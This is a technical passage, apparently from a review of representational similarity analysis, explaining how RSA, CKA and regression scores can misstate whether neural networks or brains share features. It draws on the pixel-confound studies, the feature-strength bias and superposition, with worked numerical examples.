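You et al. then weighted each shared link by how well the two models agreed on its length, after putting their distances on a common scale. The weight was exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂|/t), where d₁ and d₂ are the two lengths and a smaller t is stricter. At t = 0.1, a 10% disagreement reduces a link's weight to 0.39. The average score at this setting fell to 39% of its unweighted value for neighbours and 35% for trees, and at t = 0.01 both fell to about 6%. The rise in scores with model size also flattened, both locally and globally, which is more informative because stricter weights lower the scores almost by construction. On this evidence,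 larger models increasingly agree on which inputs belong together, but there is much less sign that they converge on exact distances.

### From converging scores to shared features

A score above the shuffled baseline shows only that the two models have something in common. If the captioned pictures include buildings and animals, a vision model and a language model will score above the baseline even if they agree only on separating these two groups. When inputs fall into groups, Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling only within each group. A score above this stricter baseline would be evidence that the models share finer distinctions, but it would not identify them.

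Matching nearest neighbours also provide little evidence that two networks share weak features. Networks X and Y have the same nearest neighbours for all four inputs, although Y does not represent b. A vision model and a language model could have almost all the same nearest neighbours even if one of them lacked a feature that rarely affects which inputs are closest.

A similarity score can rise without models acquiring more features in common. If further training made a and b equally strong in both X and Z, the CKA between X and Z would rise from 0.22 to 1, but neither network would have gained a feature. Larger models might also become more alike because they fit less noise or need less superposition. Similarly, the weak convergence of distances does not show that large models have different features, since X and Z have the same features but different distances. Finding out whether models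 converge on a particular feature would require testing for it directly in small and large models of both kinds.

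## High similarity between networks that use different features

Researchers often rely on a similarity score when they claim that two networks, or a network and a brain, use the same features. The claim depends on four premises:

1. The two geometries, meaning the patterns of distances between activations, match on the tested inputs.
2. They would also match on other inputs.
3. The same features produce the geometry in both networks.
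4. Both networks use those features to produce their outputs.

A high RSA or CKA score supports the first premise if it exceeds the score expected by chance. The other three premises need separate evidence. The third would follow from the second if the two geometries matched exactly on every possible input, because the activations could then differ only by a rotation and an overall scale. But real scores are below 1 and come from a limited set of inputs.

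Researchers who write that two systems have "similar representations" often mean only that their representational geometries are similar. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) objects that the phrase encourages readers to infer similar mechanisms as well, and reports four studies testing that inference.

### Two kernels that agree on one set of inputs

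The first study used two systems with known rules, whose inputs are points in a plane. In one system, the similarity of two points depends only on the distance between them, through an RBF kernel. In the other, it depends only on the cosine of the angle between them at the origin.

Dataset A has a cluster of birds and a cluster of bicycles, centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1). Dataset B has dogs and aeroplanes, centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8). A few points show how the datasets differ:

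| Pair of inputs | Squared distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| A, same cluster: (1, 8) and (1.5, 7.5) | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| A, different clusters: (1, 8) and (8, 1) | 98 | 0.25 |
| B, same cluster: (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) | 2 | 0.60 |
| B, different clusters: (1, 1) and (8, 8) | 98 | 1.00 |

In dataset A, points that are close together also lie in nearly the same direction, so the two systems' similarity tables are highly correlated. In dataset B, both clusters lie in the same direction from the origin. The first system separates them but the second does not, so the correlation is low.

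Dujmović and colleagues call the agreement on dataset A a mimic effect, in which systems that respond to different properties have matching geometries. This effect contradicts the third premise. They call the change between datasets a modulation effect, which contradicts the second premise. Because they chose both the rules and the data, the study proves only that these effects are possible.

### A pixel that copies a network's geometry

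The second study produced the same effects in image classifiers. Dujmović and colleagues trained VGG-16, already pre-trained on ImageNet, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and measured the median dissimilarity between each pair of classes at its last convolutional layer. A search algorithm then looked for ten pixel positions, one per class, whose pairwise distances followed the same order as these dissimilarities. It kept random arrangements with a rank correlation above 0.7 and adjusted them until the correlation exceeded 0.9.

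Other copies of VGG-16 were trained on the same pictures with one pixel marked in each, at a position that indicated the class. These networks classified marked pictures perfectly but did little better than guessing on unmarked ones. The ordinary network, trained without the marks, was equally accurate on both. The networks trained on marked pictures therefore relied on the pixel, while the ordinary network ignored it and used the rest of the picture. Yet on marked pictures, the RSA score between the two kinds of network was about as high as between two ordinary networks.

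The high score came from the positions of the pixels, not from the ImageNet weights that all these networks started with. If the networks had kept similar activations at the last convolutional layer, and only the classifier on top had learned to use the pixel, the positions would not have affected the score. But Dujmović and colleagues also trained networks on pixel positions whose distances were unrelated or opposite to the class dissimilarities. These controls had the same starting weights and relied on the pixel just as completely, but their scores were much lower. On unmarked pictures, the scores were low for every arrangement.

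The choice of test pictures probably raised the similarity scores. Because pictures within a CIFAR-10 class vary greatly, the scores came from only 50 pictures, the five in each class whose activations were closest to the class's average pattern. This removes much of the variation within classes and leaves the differences between classes, which the pixels copied. There is no obvious reason why a pixel network would reproduce the finer differences between two pictures of dogs.

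### Monkey and human recordings

The third study replaced the ordinary network with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects, of two macaques. The monkeys had seen 3,200 pictures in eight categories. Dujmović and colleagues added a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels to each picture, positioned so that the distances between categories matched those in the recordings. They trained networks on these pictures from random starting weights, so that no ImageNet features could remain. The networks did no better than guessing when the patches were removed. On pictures with the patches, they were as similar to the monkey recordings as a network that had learned from ImageNet and the original pictures.

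The main analysis used average distances between eight categories, which gives only 28 numbers to match. But a comparison across all 3,200 pictures gave similar results, so the averaging does not explain the match.

In both studies, the experimenters searched for pixel positions that reproduced a geometry they already knew. A natural confound would rarely match so well by chance, so the fourth study did not search for positions. It used recordings from people and the 92 pictures from the earlier comparison of human and monkey brains. The pictures fall into six categories arranged in a hierarchy. Human faces, human bodies, animal faces and animal bodies are animate, while natural and artificial objects are inanimate. Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels by hand so that categories close together in the hierarchy had pixels in nearby positions.

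Networks trained on five such arrangements matched the human recordings as well as a normally trained network did, while networks trained on randomly placed pixels matched them significantly less well. A cue that follows the category hierarchy can therefore produce the usual score without copying the details of a brain's geometry. Colour and texture could plausibly follow that hierarchy. Dogs resemble cats more than ships in colour, texture and shape, so a system that used texture and one that used shape might have similar geometries.

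From this result, Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaken inferences from high RSA scores are likely, not just possible. This conclusion is stronger than their evidence, because the fourth study shows what would happen if a cue followed the hierarchy but does not measure how many cues in real pictures follow it. They acknowledge that their studies cannot establish whether confounds explain any published score.

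### Choosing inputs that separate the features

Different inputs could have exposed all of these confounds. Removing the pixel lowered the scores, and moving it to a position that belonged to another class would have changed the pixel networks' answers. A defender of similarity scores can therefore accept the mimic effect and argue that the remedy is to choose better inputs.

A small model shows how much the inputs need to change. Suppose one network has a single unit for colour and another has a single unit for shape, each with values of 1 and −1 that are equally common. Red usually goes with square and blue with circle, but a share q of the inputs break this pattern. The correlation between the units is (1 − q) − q, and with one unit in each network, CKA is the square of the correlation:

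CKA = (1 − 2q)².

CKA is still 0.96 when 1% of the inputs are exceptions and 0.81 when 5% are. It reaches 0 only when half are exceptions. Testing on the exceptions alone would bring CKA back to 1, because every red input would be a circle and every blue input a square. The test needs all four combinations of color and shape in equal numbers. A large collection of natural images may contain many exceptions and still give a misleading score.

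The experimenter also has to know which features to separate. Dujmović and colleagues point out that common remedies for confounds, such as cross-validation and balancing the data, are of limited use when the confound is unknown and present throughout the dataset. They recommend more varied datasets, controlled experiments that manipulate the suspected feature, and "controversial stimuli", which are inputs on which different models make conflicting predictions. Experimenters can use these stimuli to look for disagreement without first identifying the feature responsible.

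RSA gives stronger evidence about features when one of the two tables comes from an explicit hypothesis, such as the dissimilarities a brain region would produce if it responded only to brightness. But as with label alignment, another feature that varies with brightness could produce the same table.

Some philosophers would consider the third premise unnecessary. According to holism, a representation gets its content from its relations to other representations in the same system, so two systems with the same geometry represent the same things by definition. But then the conclusion is no longer about features such as shape or texture. The second premise also remains a problem, because the pixel networks had matching geometries on marked pictures but different ones on unmarked pictures.

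### Similarity that training did not create

Even without a planted confound, two networks can have similar geometries because both preserve similarities between the pictures themselves. Hermann and Lampinen found that the untrained networks in their experiments retained colour best, then shape, then texture. They also used RSA to compare networks trained on the same task from different starting weights:

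| Pair of networks | Mean RSA score |
|---|---|
| Both trained to classify shape | 0.62 |
| Both untrained | 0.62 |
| Both trained to classify texture | 0.41 |

Treating a similarity of 0.6 as a sign of shared learning would wrongly include networks that had learned nothing and miss networks that had learned the same texture task. Shuffling the pictures to correct for chance would not remove the untrained networks' similarity, because both networks do respond alike to similar pictures. Using untrained networks as a baseline would show how much similarity exists without learning.

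RSA similarity did depend on what the networks had learned. Networks trained on the same task were much more similar than networks trained on different tasks, and architecture and layer had much less influence. But networks trained on one task were more similar to untrained networks than to networks trained on another task. This is probably because each kind of training strengthens one feature and weakens the others, while an untrained network still has a mixture of features. Similarly, a network that represented a and b equally strongly would have a CKA of 0.78 with both X and Z, even though the CKA between X and Z is only 0.22.

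### A strong feature that hides a weak one

The third premise can also be partly true, because two networks may share one feature that accounts for most of the similarity score but differ in their other features. Hermann and Lampinen showed this with inputs of 32 binary digits. Half of the digits carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute, and the other half carried a hard feature based on exclusive or, an operation that no linear layer can compute. Networks trained to report both features had geometries very similar to those of networks trained on labels that the easy feature predicted perfectly. It was therefore difficult to tell from the score that the two-task networks had also learned the hard feature.

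Lampinen and colleagues examined the cause in 2024. They trained small fully connected networks to compute two features, each with a separate output. The easy feature was the value of one binary input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to compute both perfectly, including on new inputs. To measure how strongly each feature was represented, the researchers used linear regression to predict the last hidden layer's activations from the feature's value, and recorded the share of variance explained.

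That share was over 50% for the easy feature and only about 5% for the hard one, according to Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, which discusses the same experiment. If each feature had a principal component of its own, deleting the hard one would leave a layer whose CKA with the original was at least

√(1 − 5²/(50² + 5²)) ≈ 0.995.

A network could therefore lose one of the two things it had learned without a noticeable change in the score.

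Principal component analysis misses the hard feature for the same reason. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first two components of a network's activations, the network still output the easy feature with perfect accuracy but did no better than chance on the hard one. Its accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four components. A plot of the first two components showed two distinct clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. Adding more easy features to the task pushed the hard one into later components.

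Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gave misleading results for networks trained on different pairs of features. By this measure, two networks that computed the same pair of hard features could be less similar to each other than either was to a network that computed only easy features. The main analysis used Euclidean distances, which are sensitive to variance, but cosine distances gave similar results.

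### Why some features are stronger than others

Part of the difference comes from the order in which the networks learned the features. They learned the easy feature almost immediately, and its share of the variance kept growing while they learned the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature first, the difference shrank but did not disappear.

The rest of the gap seems to come from the number of ways to compute a hard feature. A network can combine the four inputs through different intermediate steps, which produce different patterns of activation. Regression on the final answer, odd or even, misses much of that activity. A second measure therefore used the variance explained by all 16 possible patterns of the four inputs. By this measure, a large gap remained when networks were trained on both features together, but it disappeared when they were trained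 on the hard feature first.

Features present in 10% of the training inputs also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, although the networks learned both perfectly. The variance a feature explains therefore depends partly on the history of training and the make-up of the data, neither of which need affect what the trained network can do.

The dominant feature isn't always the easiest, so one has to measure which feature dominates a particular network. In pictures of single objects, ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour first. Fully connected networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training, slightly favoured the hard feature by the end.

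### From representing a feature to using it

The fourth premise can fail even when the first three are true. Suppose two networks both have the colour-and-shape layer from the first section, but the next step adds the layer's two units in one network and subtracts one from the other in the second network. The two layers have a CKA of 1 on any inputs, but the first network uses only colour and the second uses only shape.

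Trained networks tend to suppress features they do not need, so finding the same feature in two networks is some evidence that both use it, though the evidence is weaker for easy features. In another experiment with binary digits, Hermann and Lampinen varied how often the easy feature matched the label, while the hard feature matched it 90% of the time. A linear probe could recover the easy feature fairly accurately even when it was unrelated to the label, but could recover the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. They measured use by testing each network on inputs where one of the two features no longer predicted the label. When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, networks relied on it more than on the hard feature, even though the hard feature was more predictive.

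A network can also make full use of a feature that it represents weakly. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed this for their easy and hard features. For each feature, they predicted the average activations with the feature present and with it absent, and took the difference as the feature's direction. They then added or subtracted multiples of this direction from the activations for every test input. Moving along the easy feature's direction reversed all of the network's answers about that feature without changing its answers about the hard one. Moving along the hard feature's direction reversed all of the answers about the hard feature without changing those about the easy one, unless the change was extremely large.

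Smaller changes to the activations were enough to reverse the answers about the hard feature, because its two values lay closer together in activation space. The feature's low variance therefore did not mean that it had little effect on the output.

Variance can still affect later learning. The same researchers trained new classifiers on a network's activations, using a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. A similarity score that favours strong features may therefore indicate what a later system would learn from the activations, even if it poorly reflects what the network already computes.

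### Whether a different score would help

In their 2025 discussion, Lampinen and colleagues argue that correcting this bias with a score that ignores variance would create another. A network with two outputs can use at most two directions of its last hidden layer to produce them. If that layer has dozens of units, a score that counts all directions equally will mostly compare directions with no effect on the output. Stricter scores that match individual units still rely on correlations, which the strongest features dominate.

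Interventions provide better evidence, but only about the directions researchers test. If they choose those directions with principal components or regression, they may miss weak ones. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the contribution of another, which makes the first look like the only cause. The 2025 paper recommends studying behaviour thoroughly first. In the easy-and-hard network, this would reveal that the dominant feature explains only one of the two outputs, so researchers would know to look for another.

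The problem also affects neuroscientists, who often measure how well one person's brain activity predicts another's and treat the result as a ceiling for any model of the brain. But networks trained on several hard features were less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy features of the same inputs. If brains behaved this way, a model could reach the ceiling without computing the hard features. Researchers don't yet know whether brains also represent simple features more strongly.

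Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, as an extreme case. The system uses the information at every step, yet its internal states are designed to be unreadable. A system can therefore compute with a feature without representing it in any easily readable form. Ordinary networks are unlikely to work this way, because such calculations are usually too slow to be practical.

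They do not conclude that similarity scores are useless, since two-task networks resemble easy-task networks because both compute the easy feature. The apparent convergence of different models may likewise reflect the easiest features, which almost any training would produce. They also consider a more optimistic possibility, that efficient computation and learning dynamics push different systems towards the same solutions. A high score alone is compatible with both explanations.

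### The same geometry from differently organised units

"Using the same features" can also mean using them through similar units and connections. Bertram and colleagues call this encoding alignment and distinguish it from decoding alignment, which concerns what one can read from the whole population of units. RSA and CKA measure decoding alignment. To measure encoding alignment, the researchers treat each unit as a point, place units with similar responses close together, and compare the shapes of the resulting clouds of points.

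Their digit classifiers, which an extra training term pushed towards groups of units with the same preferred digit, show how far the two can separate. They trained networks with different strengths of the term and compared each with a network trained without it:

| Strength of the term | Accuracy | RSA | CKA | Encoding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.943 |
| 5 | 98.5% | 0.982 | 0.990 | 0.706 |
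| 10 | 98.4% | 0.968 | 0.982 | 0.466 |
| 50 | 98.3% | 0.897 | 0.936 | 0.284 |

The fall in encoding similarity is unsurprising, because the added term acts directly on similarities between units. The small change in RSA and CKA up to a strength of 10 is more informative. At a strength of 50, CKA fell below 0.976, the typical value for two ordinary networks, so a strong enough reorganisation does lower CKA.

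The reorganisation also affected how the networks produced their answers. At a strength of 10, the sets of units that contributed to different digits overlapped less than in ordinary networks (0.407 compared with 0.463), and units that preferred the same digit were more strongly connected. Both differences were statistically clear, but the difference in overlap was modest. The evidence for a difference in behaviour is weaker. The modified networks were less accurate on heavily blurred digits (28.2% compared with 31.8%), but the difference was not significant at any single level of blur.

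Bertram and colleagues found a related problem in recordings from the retina and visual cortex of mice. The 5% of neurons that contributed most to the first principal component largely reproduced the whole population's RSA and CKA scores, although they covered only a small part of its range of response types. A model that lacked most types of neuron could therefore score as highly similar to a brain.

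A second test compared two kinds of samples, each of about 100 neurons: some spread across all response types, and others drawn from ten tight groups. In the retina, CKA with the full population was 0.97 for the spread-out samples and 0.98 for the grouped ones. Results varied more in artificial networks. Grouping lowered CKA from 0.94 to 0.85 in a model of mouse visual cortex but raised it from 0.85 to 0.96 in a vision transformer.

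Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that RSA and CKA were not designed to establish that two networks share circuits. They have not yet tested their own measure against known differences in circuits between a model and a brain. The digit experiment also does not isolate the effect of grouping the units, because the added term made individual units more selective and changed the connections between them.

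## Low similarity between networks that share features

We can infer from a low similarity score that two networks represent different features only if networks with the same features rarely get low scores. Unequal feature strengths can make this inference fail, as in the case of networks X and Z. Other factors can too, and some of them affect linear regression as well as CKA. The best defence of the inference is a mathematical argument that hard tasks leave networks little freedom to differ.

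### The same features packed in different ways

In superposition, a layer has more features than units. Suppose that two networks each have two units for four features, and that only one feature is active at a time:

| Active feature | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| b | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| c | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| d | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

A linear classifier can detect every feature in both networks. Feature a, for example, is active when unit 1 is above 0.5. But the features are paired differently in the two networks. The inner product of a and c is −1 in network 1 and 0 in network 2, while the inner product of a and b is 0 in network 1 and −1 in network 2. The two Gram matrices have nonzero entries in common only on the diagonal, so their CKA is 4/8, or 0.5.

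The networks differ in which features interfere with each other. If a and c were active together, network 1 would give (0, 0), as if nothing were active, and network 2 would give (1, 1). As long as such combinations never occur, this difference doesn't affect what one can read from either layer.

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, work out the general case. Let the vector z hold the strengths of F features for one input, and let a layer of p units respond with y = Az, where p is less than F. Each column of A is the direction of one feature, so the matrix G = AᵀA lists the inner products between feature directions. If the rows of Z are the feature vectors of n inputs, the input Gram matrix is K = ZGZᵀ. For two networks that receive the same inputs, the numerator of CKA is

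tr(K₁K₂) = tr(ZᵀZ G₁ ZᵀZ G₂).

Now assume that the features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. With many inputs, ZᵀZ is then close to n times the identity matrix, and the factors of n cancel in the ratio:

CKA ≈ tr(G₁G₂) / (‖G₁‖ ‖G₂‖).

RSA has the same limit if it correlates inner products, because their average is close to zero. The score then depends only on how similarly the two networks arrange their feature directions, not on the feature values.

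To see how low the score can go, suppose that all entries of both A matrices are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The numerator tr(G₁G₂) equals the sum of the squared entries of A₂A₁ᵀ. This matrix has p² entries, each a sum of F random products with an expected square of F, so the expected total is p²F. When a network is compared with itself, the diagonal entries are larger and the expected total is pF(p + F + 1). The expected CKA is approximately the ratio of these totals, p/(p + F + 1).

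Two networks with 100 units each that both represent the same 1,000 features have a predicted similarity of 0.09. In simulations with 1,000 features, Liu and colleagues found that RSA, CKA and linear regression scores closely followed their predictions.

Linear regression, which correctly gave X and Z a perfect score, also gives a low score here. The 100 units of one network span 100 of the 1,000 dimensions of feature space, so on average they explain only a tenth of the variance in the other network's units.

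Shuffling the inputs would at least show that the networks have something in common. With 10,000 inputs, the average CKA after shuffling would be about 0.01, well below 0.09.

Whether the features are still recoverable depends on how many are active at once. In compressed sensing theory, one can recover a sparse vector exactly from fewer measurements than it has entries if the measurements roughly preserve distances between sparse vectors. When k of F features are active, recovery from random projections takes a number of units proportional to k ln(F/k). For 10 active features out of 1,000, this expression is about 46, though the actual number of units needed may differ by a constant factor. Recovery generally requires a nonlinear method, so a linear probe may fail to read a feature that is still recoverable.

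### Fewer shared features, higher score

Superposition can also give networks that share fewer features a higher similarity score. Liu and colleagues simulated pairs of networks with 1,000 features each and varied how many features the two networks shared. Some pairs that shared only part of their features had a higher CKA than pairs that shared all of them, because the pairs with identical features included a more compressed network.

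The calculation above predicts when this happens. If a share u of the features is common to both networks, and they have p and q units, the expected CKA is approximately

u √(p/(p + F + 1)) √(q/(q + F + 1)).

In one setting, about 50 features were active at a time and the first network had roughly 450 units. The formula gives a CKA of 0.20 if the second network has 150 units and shares every feature, and 0.22 if it has 450 units and shares only 70% of the features. A researcher who ranked the two pairs by CKA would conclude that the second pair has more in common.

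By the same formula, increasing the number of units from 100 to 500 raises the expected score for 1,000 shared features from 0.09 to 0.33. Liu and colleagues propose this as an explanation for why larger models score as more similar. But the trend in CKA with model size largely disappeared after Gröger and colleagues calibrated the scores, which leaves much less growth for reduced superposition to explain. The calibration removes only chance similarity, so it should have preserved an increase caused by reduced superposition.

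### Comparing features after a sparse autoencoder

If compressing features into fewer units lowers the similarity score, recovering the features before comparing networks should raise it. Liu and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 1,024 features, of which 32 or 64 were active at a time. They trained pairs of networks to compress and reconstruct the features. As the number of units fell, one network's activations became worse at predicting the other's. The features recovered from the first network still predicted the second network's activations almost perfectly, until there were too few units to recover the features.

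That version had access to the true features during training. SAEs trained only on the activations did somewhat worse, but still much better than the raw activations. Liu and colleagues gave these SAEs the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time, which nobody knows for a real network.

The test on real networks used versions of DINO, which learns from pictures without labels, and CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. Liu and colleagues compared 630 pairs of layers on ImageNet pictures. For each pair, they used linear regression to predict one layer's activations, first from the other layer's activations and then from the other layer's SAE code. Predictions from the SAE code were more accurate for most pairs.

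This gain is weak evidence of superposition because the two SAEs in a pair were trained jointly, with an objective that included reconstructing each network's activations from the other network's code. The codes had therefore been optimised for the prediction that the test measured. Testing on 10,000 held-out pictures rules out memorisation but does not remove this advantage.

Regression from the codes was also more flexible than regression from the activations. Each code had twice as many entries as its layer had units, and the SAE kept only the 64 largest. A linear regression from the code is therefore a nonlinear regression from the activations, and it could fit better than a linear one whenever two layers have a nonlinear relationship, even without superposition. A fairer test would train the SAEs separately and compare them with random SAEs of the same size and with an equally flexible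 nonlinear regression.

In a second comparison, Liu and colleagues used SAE reconstructions as the targets instead of real activations. The codes usually scored higher there too, as the theory predicts. But the reconstructions are in superposition by construction, so this result cannot show that the original activations are too.

### Matching units and matching SAE features

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained the SAEs separately. They studied scores that match individual units. Superposition can lower these scores too. If each unit in one network responds to a single feature and each unit in the other mixes three equally, the best match has a correlation of 1/√3, or about 0.58. If both networks mix features in pairs, but one pairs feature 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 while the other pairs 2 with 3 and 4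 with 5, matched units have a correlation of only 0.5.

Training can lead two networks to arrange the same features differently across their units. In one experiment, pairs of small networks with 8, 16 or 32 units learned to compress 64 sparse features from different starting weights. The weights of these networks show directly which features each unit carries. Across the features that both networks represented, almost every unit had a correlation below 0.5 with its best match in the other network.

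Matching SAE features instead of units raised the score considerably for networks with 16 or 32 units but lowered it for networks with 8 units, possibly because the two 8-unit networks had few features in common. Both 32-unit networks represented nearly all 64 features, and their score was close to 1.

The results for image classifiers were less uniform. Longon and colleagues compared pairs of ResNet-50 networks and pairs of vision transformers, where the two networks in each pair had different starting weights. SAEs raised the matching score in the deep layer of both architectures and in the transformer's intermediate layer, but lowered it in the ResNet's intermediate layer. The researchers suggest that this layer has simpler features with little superposition, so the SAE's errors outweighed its benefits. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot easily count against the hypothesis if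 a gain is taken as evidence of superposition and a loss as evidence of SAE error.

Linear regression also gave mixed results. SAE features from one network generally predicted the other network's units better than the first network's own units did. But when SAE features replaced both networks' activations, prediction was worse than with the original units in every case except the 32-unit networks. SAE features also improved predictions of human brain scans, by 13.9% for ResNet-50 and 3.5% for the transformer in the person whose results the paper reports in detail. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs may have constructed new features instead of recovering ones the networks already had.

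A low score between SAE features would not settle the matter either, because SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features.

### How far the theory applies to trained networks

The prediction of 0.09 assumes that the features are equally strong and uncorrelated, and that the networks arrange them in unrelated ways. Many trained networks do not meet these conditions. Bertram and colleagues' ordinary digit classifiers had an average CKA of 0.976 with one another, which the formula could produce only if each network had about 40 times as many units as features, and in that case there would be no superposition.

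Unequal strengths are one likely reason. If feature a were three times as strong as each of b, c and d in the four-feature example, and the features were uncorrelated, CKA would rise from 0.5 to 0.81 with no change in the arrangement. Strong shared features can therefore hide the effect of superposition, just as they can hide the absence of a weak feature.

Separately trained networks may also arrange their features in related ways. Khosla and Williams found that units in different networks match better than chance, and Liu and colleagues mention face-selective cells, which recur across individuals and species. Superposition can produce low similarity scores, but how much it lowers them for particular real networks is still unknown.

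### Rotating the tuning curves of a ring

Two layers can represent the same feature with the same number of units, no superposition and equally strong responses, and still have different Gram matrices. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth demonstrate this with four neurons that encode a direction on a circle. Each neuron has a preferred direction, and the preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. A neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. Rotating all four preferred directions by 45 degrees changes the responses as follows:

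| Stimulus | Preferred directions 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | Preferred directions 45°, 135°, 225°, 315° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) |
| 90° | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) |
| 180° | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| 270° | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) |

In the first layer, all four responses are perpendicular, so the Gram matrix is the identity. In the second layer, neighbouring stimuli have an inner product of 0.5. This inner product is sin φ cos φ for a rotation of φ between 0 and 90 degrees.

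A linear readout can recover the stimulus exactly from either layer, whatever the value of φ. At most two neurons are active at once, and their preferred directions are perpendicular, so their activations are the stimulus's coordinates along those directions. The readout sums the preferred directions, each weighted by its neuron's activation.

This is consistent with the theorem that rotations preserve K, because the theorem concerns rotations of activation space, and here the neurons' preferred directions rotate on the circle of stimuli. Each neuron sets negative values to zero, so this rotation reduces the angle between the responses to the 0° and 90° stimuli from 90° to 60°. A rotation of activation space would leave that angle unchanged.

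The two layers are equivalent only for tasks that respect the symmetry of the circle. All directions must be equally common, rotating the stimulus must rotate the correct answer in the same way or leave it unchanged, and the measure of error must treat all directions alike. Reporting the direction meets these conditions, but separating 0° and 180° from 90° and 270° does not, because it singles out particular directions. A linear probe can make this separation in the first layer by adding the activations of neurons 1 and 3 and subtracting the other two. It cannot do so in the second layer, because the responses to 0° and 180° have the same sum as the responses to 90° and 270°. The difference between the Gram matrices therefore reflects a feature that is linearly readable from only one layer, though not the feature the layers were designed to encode.

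The effect on CKA is modest, since the score for the four stimuli never falls below 0.82. The effect also shrinks as the number of neurons grows, if their tuning curves keep the same width. The cosine between two stimuli can vary by up to 0.5 with four neurons, 0.10 with eight and 0.02 with sixteen. But a large layer can behave like a small one. In some of the networks that Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained, 15 neurons collapsed onto four directions, and in others a penalty on activity silenced all but four neurons.

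They also trained 1,000 networks to reconstruct rotated copies of a handwritten Japanese character. Each network learned neurons tuned to different angles, with an offset that varied between networks. The further apart two networks' offsets were, the lower their CKA, with a correlation of −0.91. The offset had no clear relationship with how accurately a network reconstructed the copies.

### Two ways to compute exclusive or

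Low similarity can also come from different intermediate steps. Hermann and Lampinen give an example with exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. One network has a unit for "both inputs are 1" (AND) and a unit for "at least one input is 1" (OR), and subtracts the first from the second. The other has one unit for each combination that makes XOR true, and adds them:

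| Inputs | AND, OR | Second only, first only | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1, 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The first network responds identically to the two inputs for which XOR is true, while in the second network those two inputs are the furthest apart. The networks' roles are reversed for the two inputs for which XOR is false. All other pairs have a squared distance of 1 in both networks. The correlation between the two sets of squared distances is −1, the lowest possible, and CKA is 0.20.

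The low scores reflect a real difference in the intermediate features. Only the first network distinguishes "both" from "neither", and only the second records which input is 1. But both networks represent XOR, so the low scores do not rule out a shared feature.

Hermann and Lampinen do not expect trained networks to differ this sharply, because a large hidden layer will probably contain units that partly support both solutions. In their experiments, similarity between networks trained on XOR was positive but much lower than between networks trained with a perfectly predictive easy feature. This is consistent with each network favouring one of several solutions. When a feature is hard to compute, a low similarity score is therefore weaker evidence that two networks differ in function.

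### Linear networks with the same function

For two-layer linear networks, we can work out exactly how the hidden representation can vary without changing the output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies networks that compute W₂W₁x, where W₁ produces the hidden layer and W₂ maps it to the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged but can change the hidden layer's Gram matrix.

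For example, suppose networks X and Z take inputs a and b and must output both. X multiplies a by 3 in the first layer and divides it by 3 in the readout, and Z does the same with b. Their outputs are identical on every input.

Braun and colleagues distinguish four kinds of solution:

| Solution | What it minimises, besides the training error | Hidden Gram matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
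| Least squares | The size of the combined map W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | The hidden activations and readout weights | Unique |
| Minimum weight norm | The weights of both layers | Unique |

For the task of outputting a and b, the squared weights of X and of Z each add up to 11.1. The smallest possible sum is 4, which a network reaches when its hidden layer holds a and b at equal strength, or is any rotation of such a layer. If training had minimised this sum, the two networks would have had a CKA of 1.

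Braun and colleagues then moved networks at random through each set of solutions and tracked their RSA scores. Scores involving a least-squares solution fluctuated unpredictably, even when both networks computed the same function. Scores between the two kinds of minimum-norm solution stayed constant. But these two kinds generally have different Gram matrices, so comparing them gives a score below 1 even when they compute the same function.

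RSA therefore tracks function in these networks only if training selects a solution with a unique Gram matrix. Low error on new data and robustness to noisy inputs don't select one, because they depend only on the combined map. Robustness to noise in the weights selects the solutions with the minimum representation norm, which share a unique Gram matrix, because the readout weights amplify errors in the first layer's weights and the hidden activations amplify errors in the readout weights. Penalties on large weights push towards the other unique Gram matrix. Many real networks are trained with such penalties, which may partly explain why separately trained networks often score as similar.

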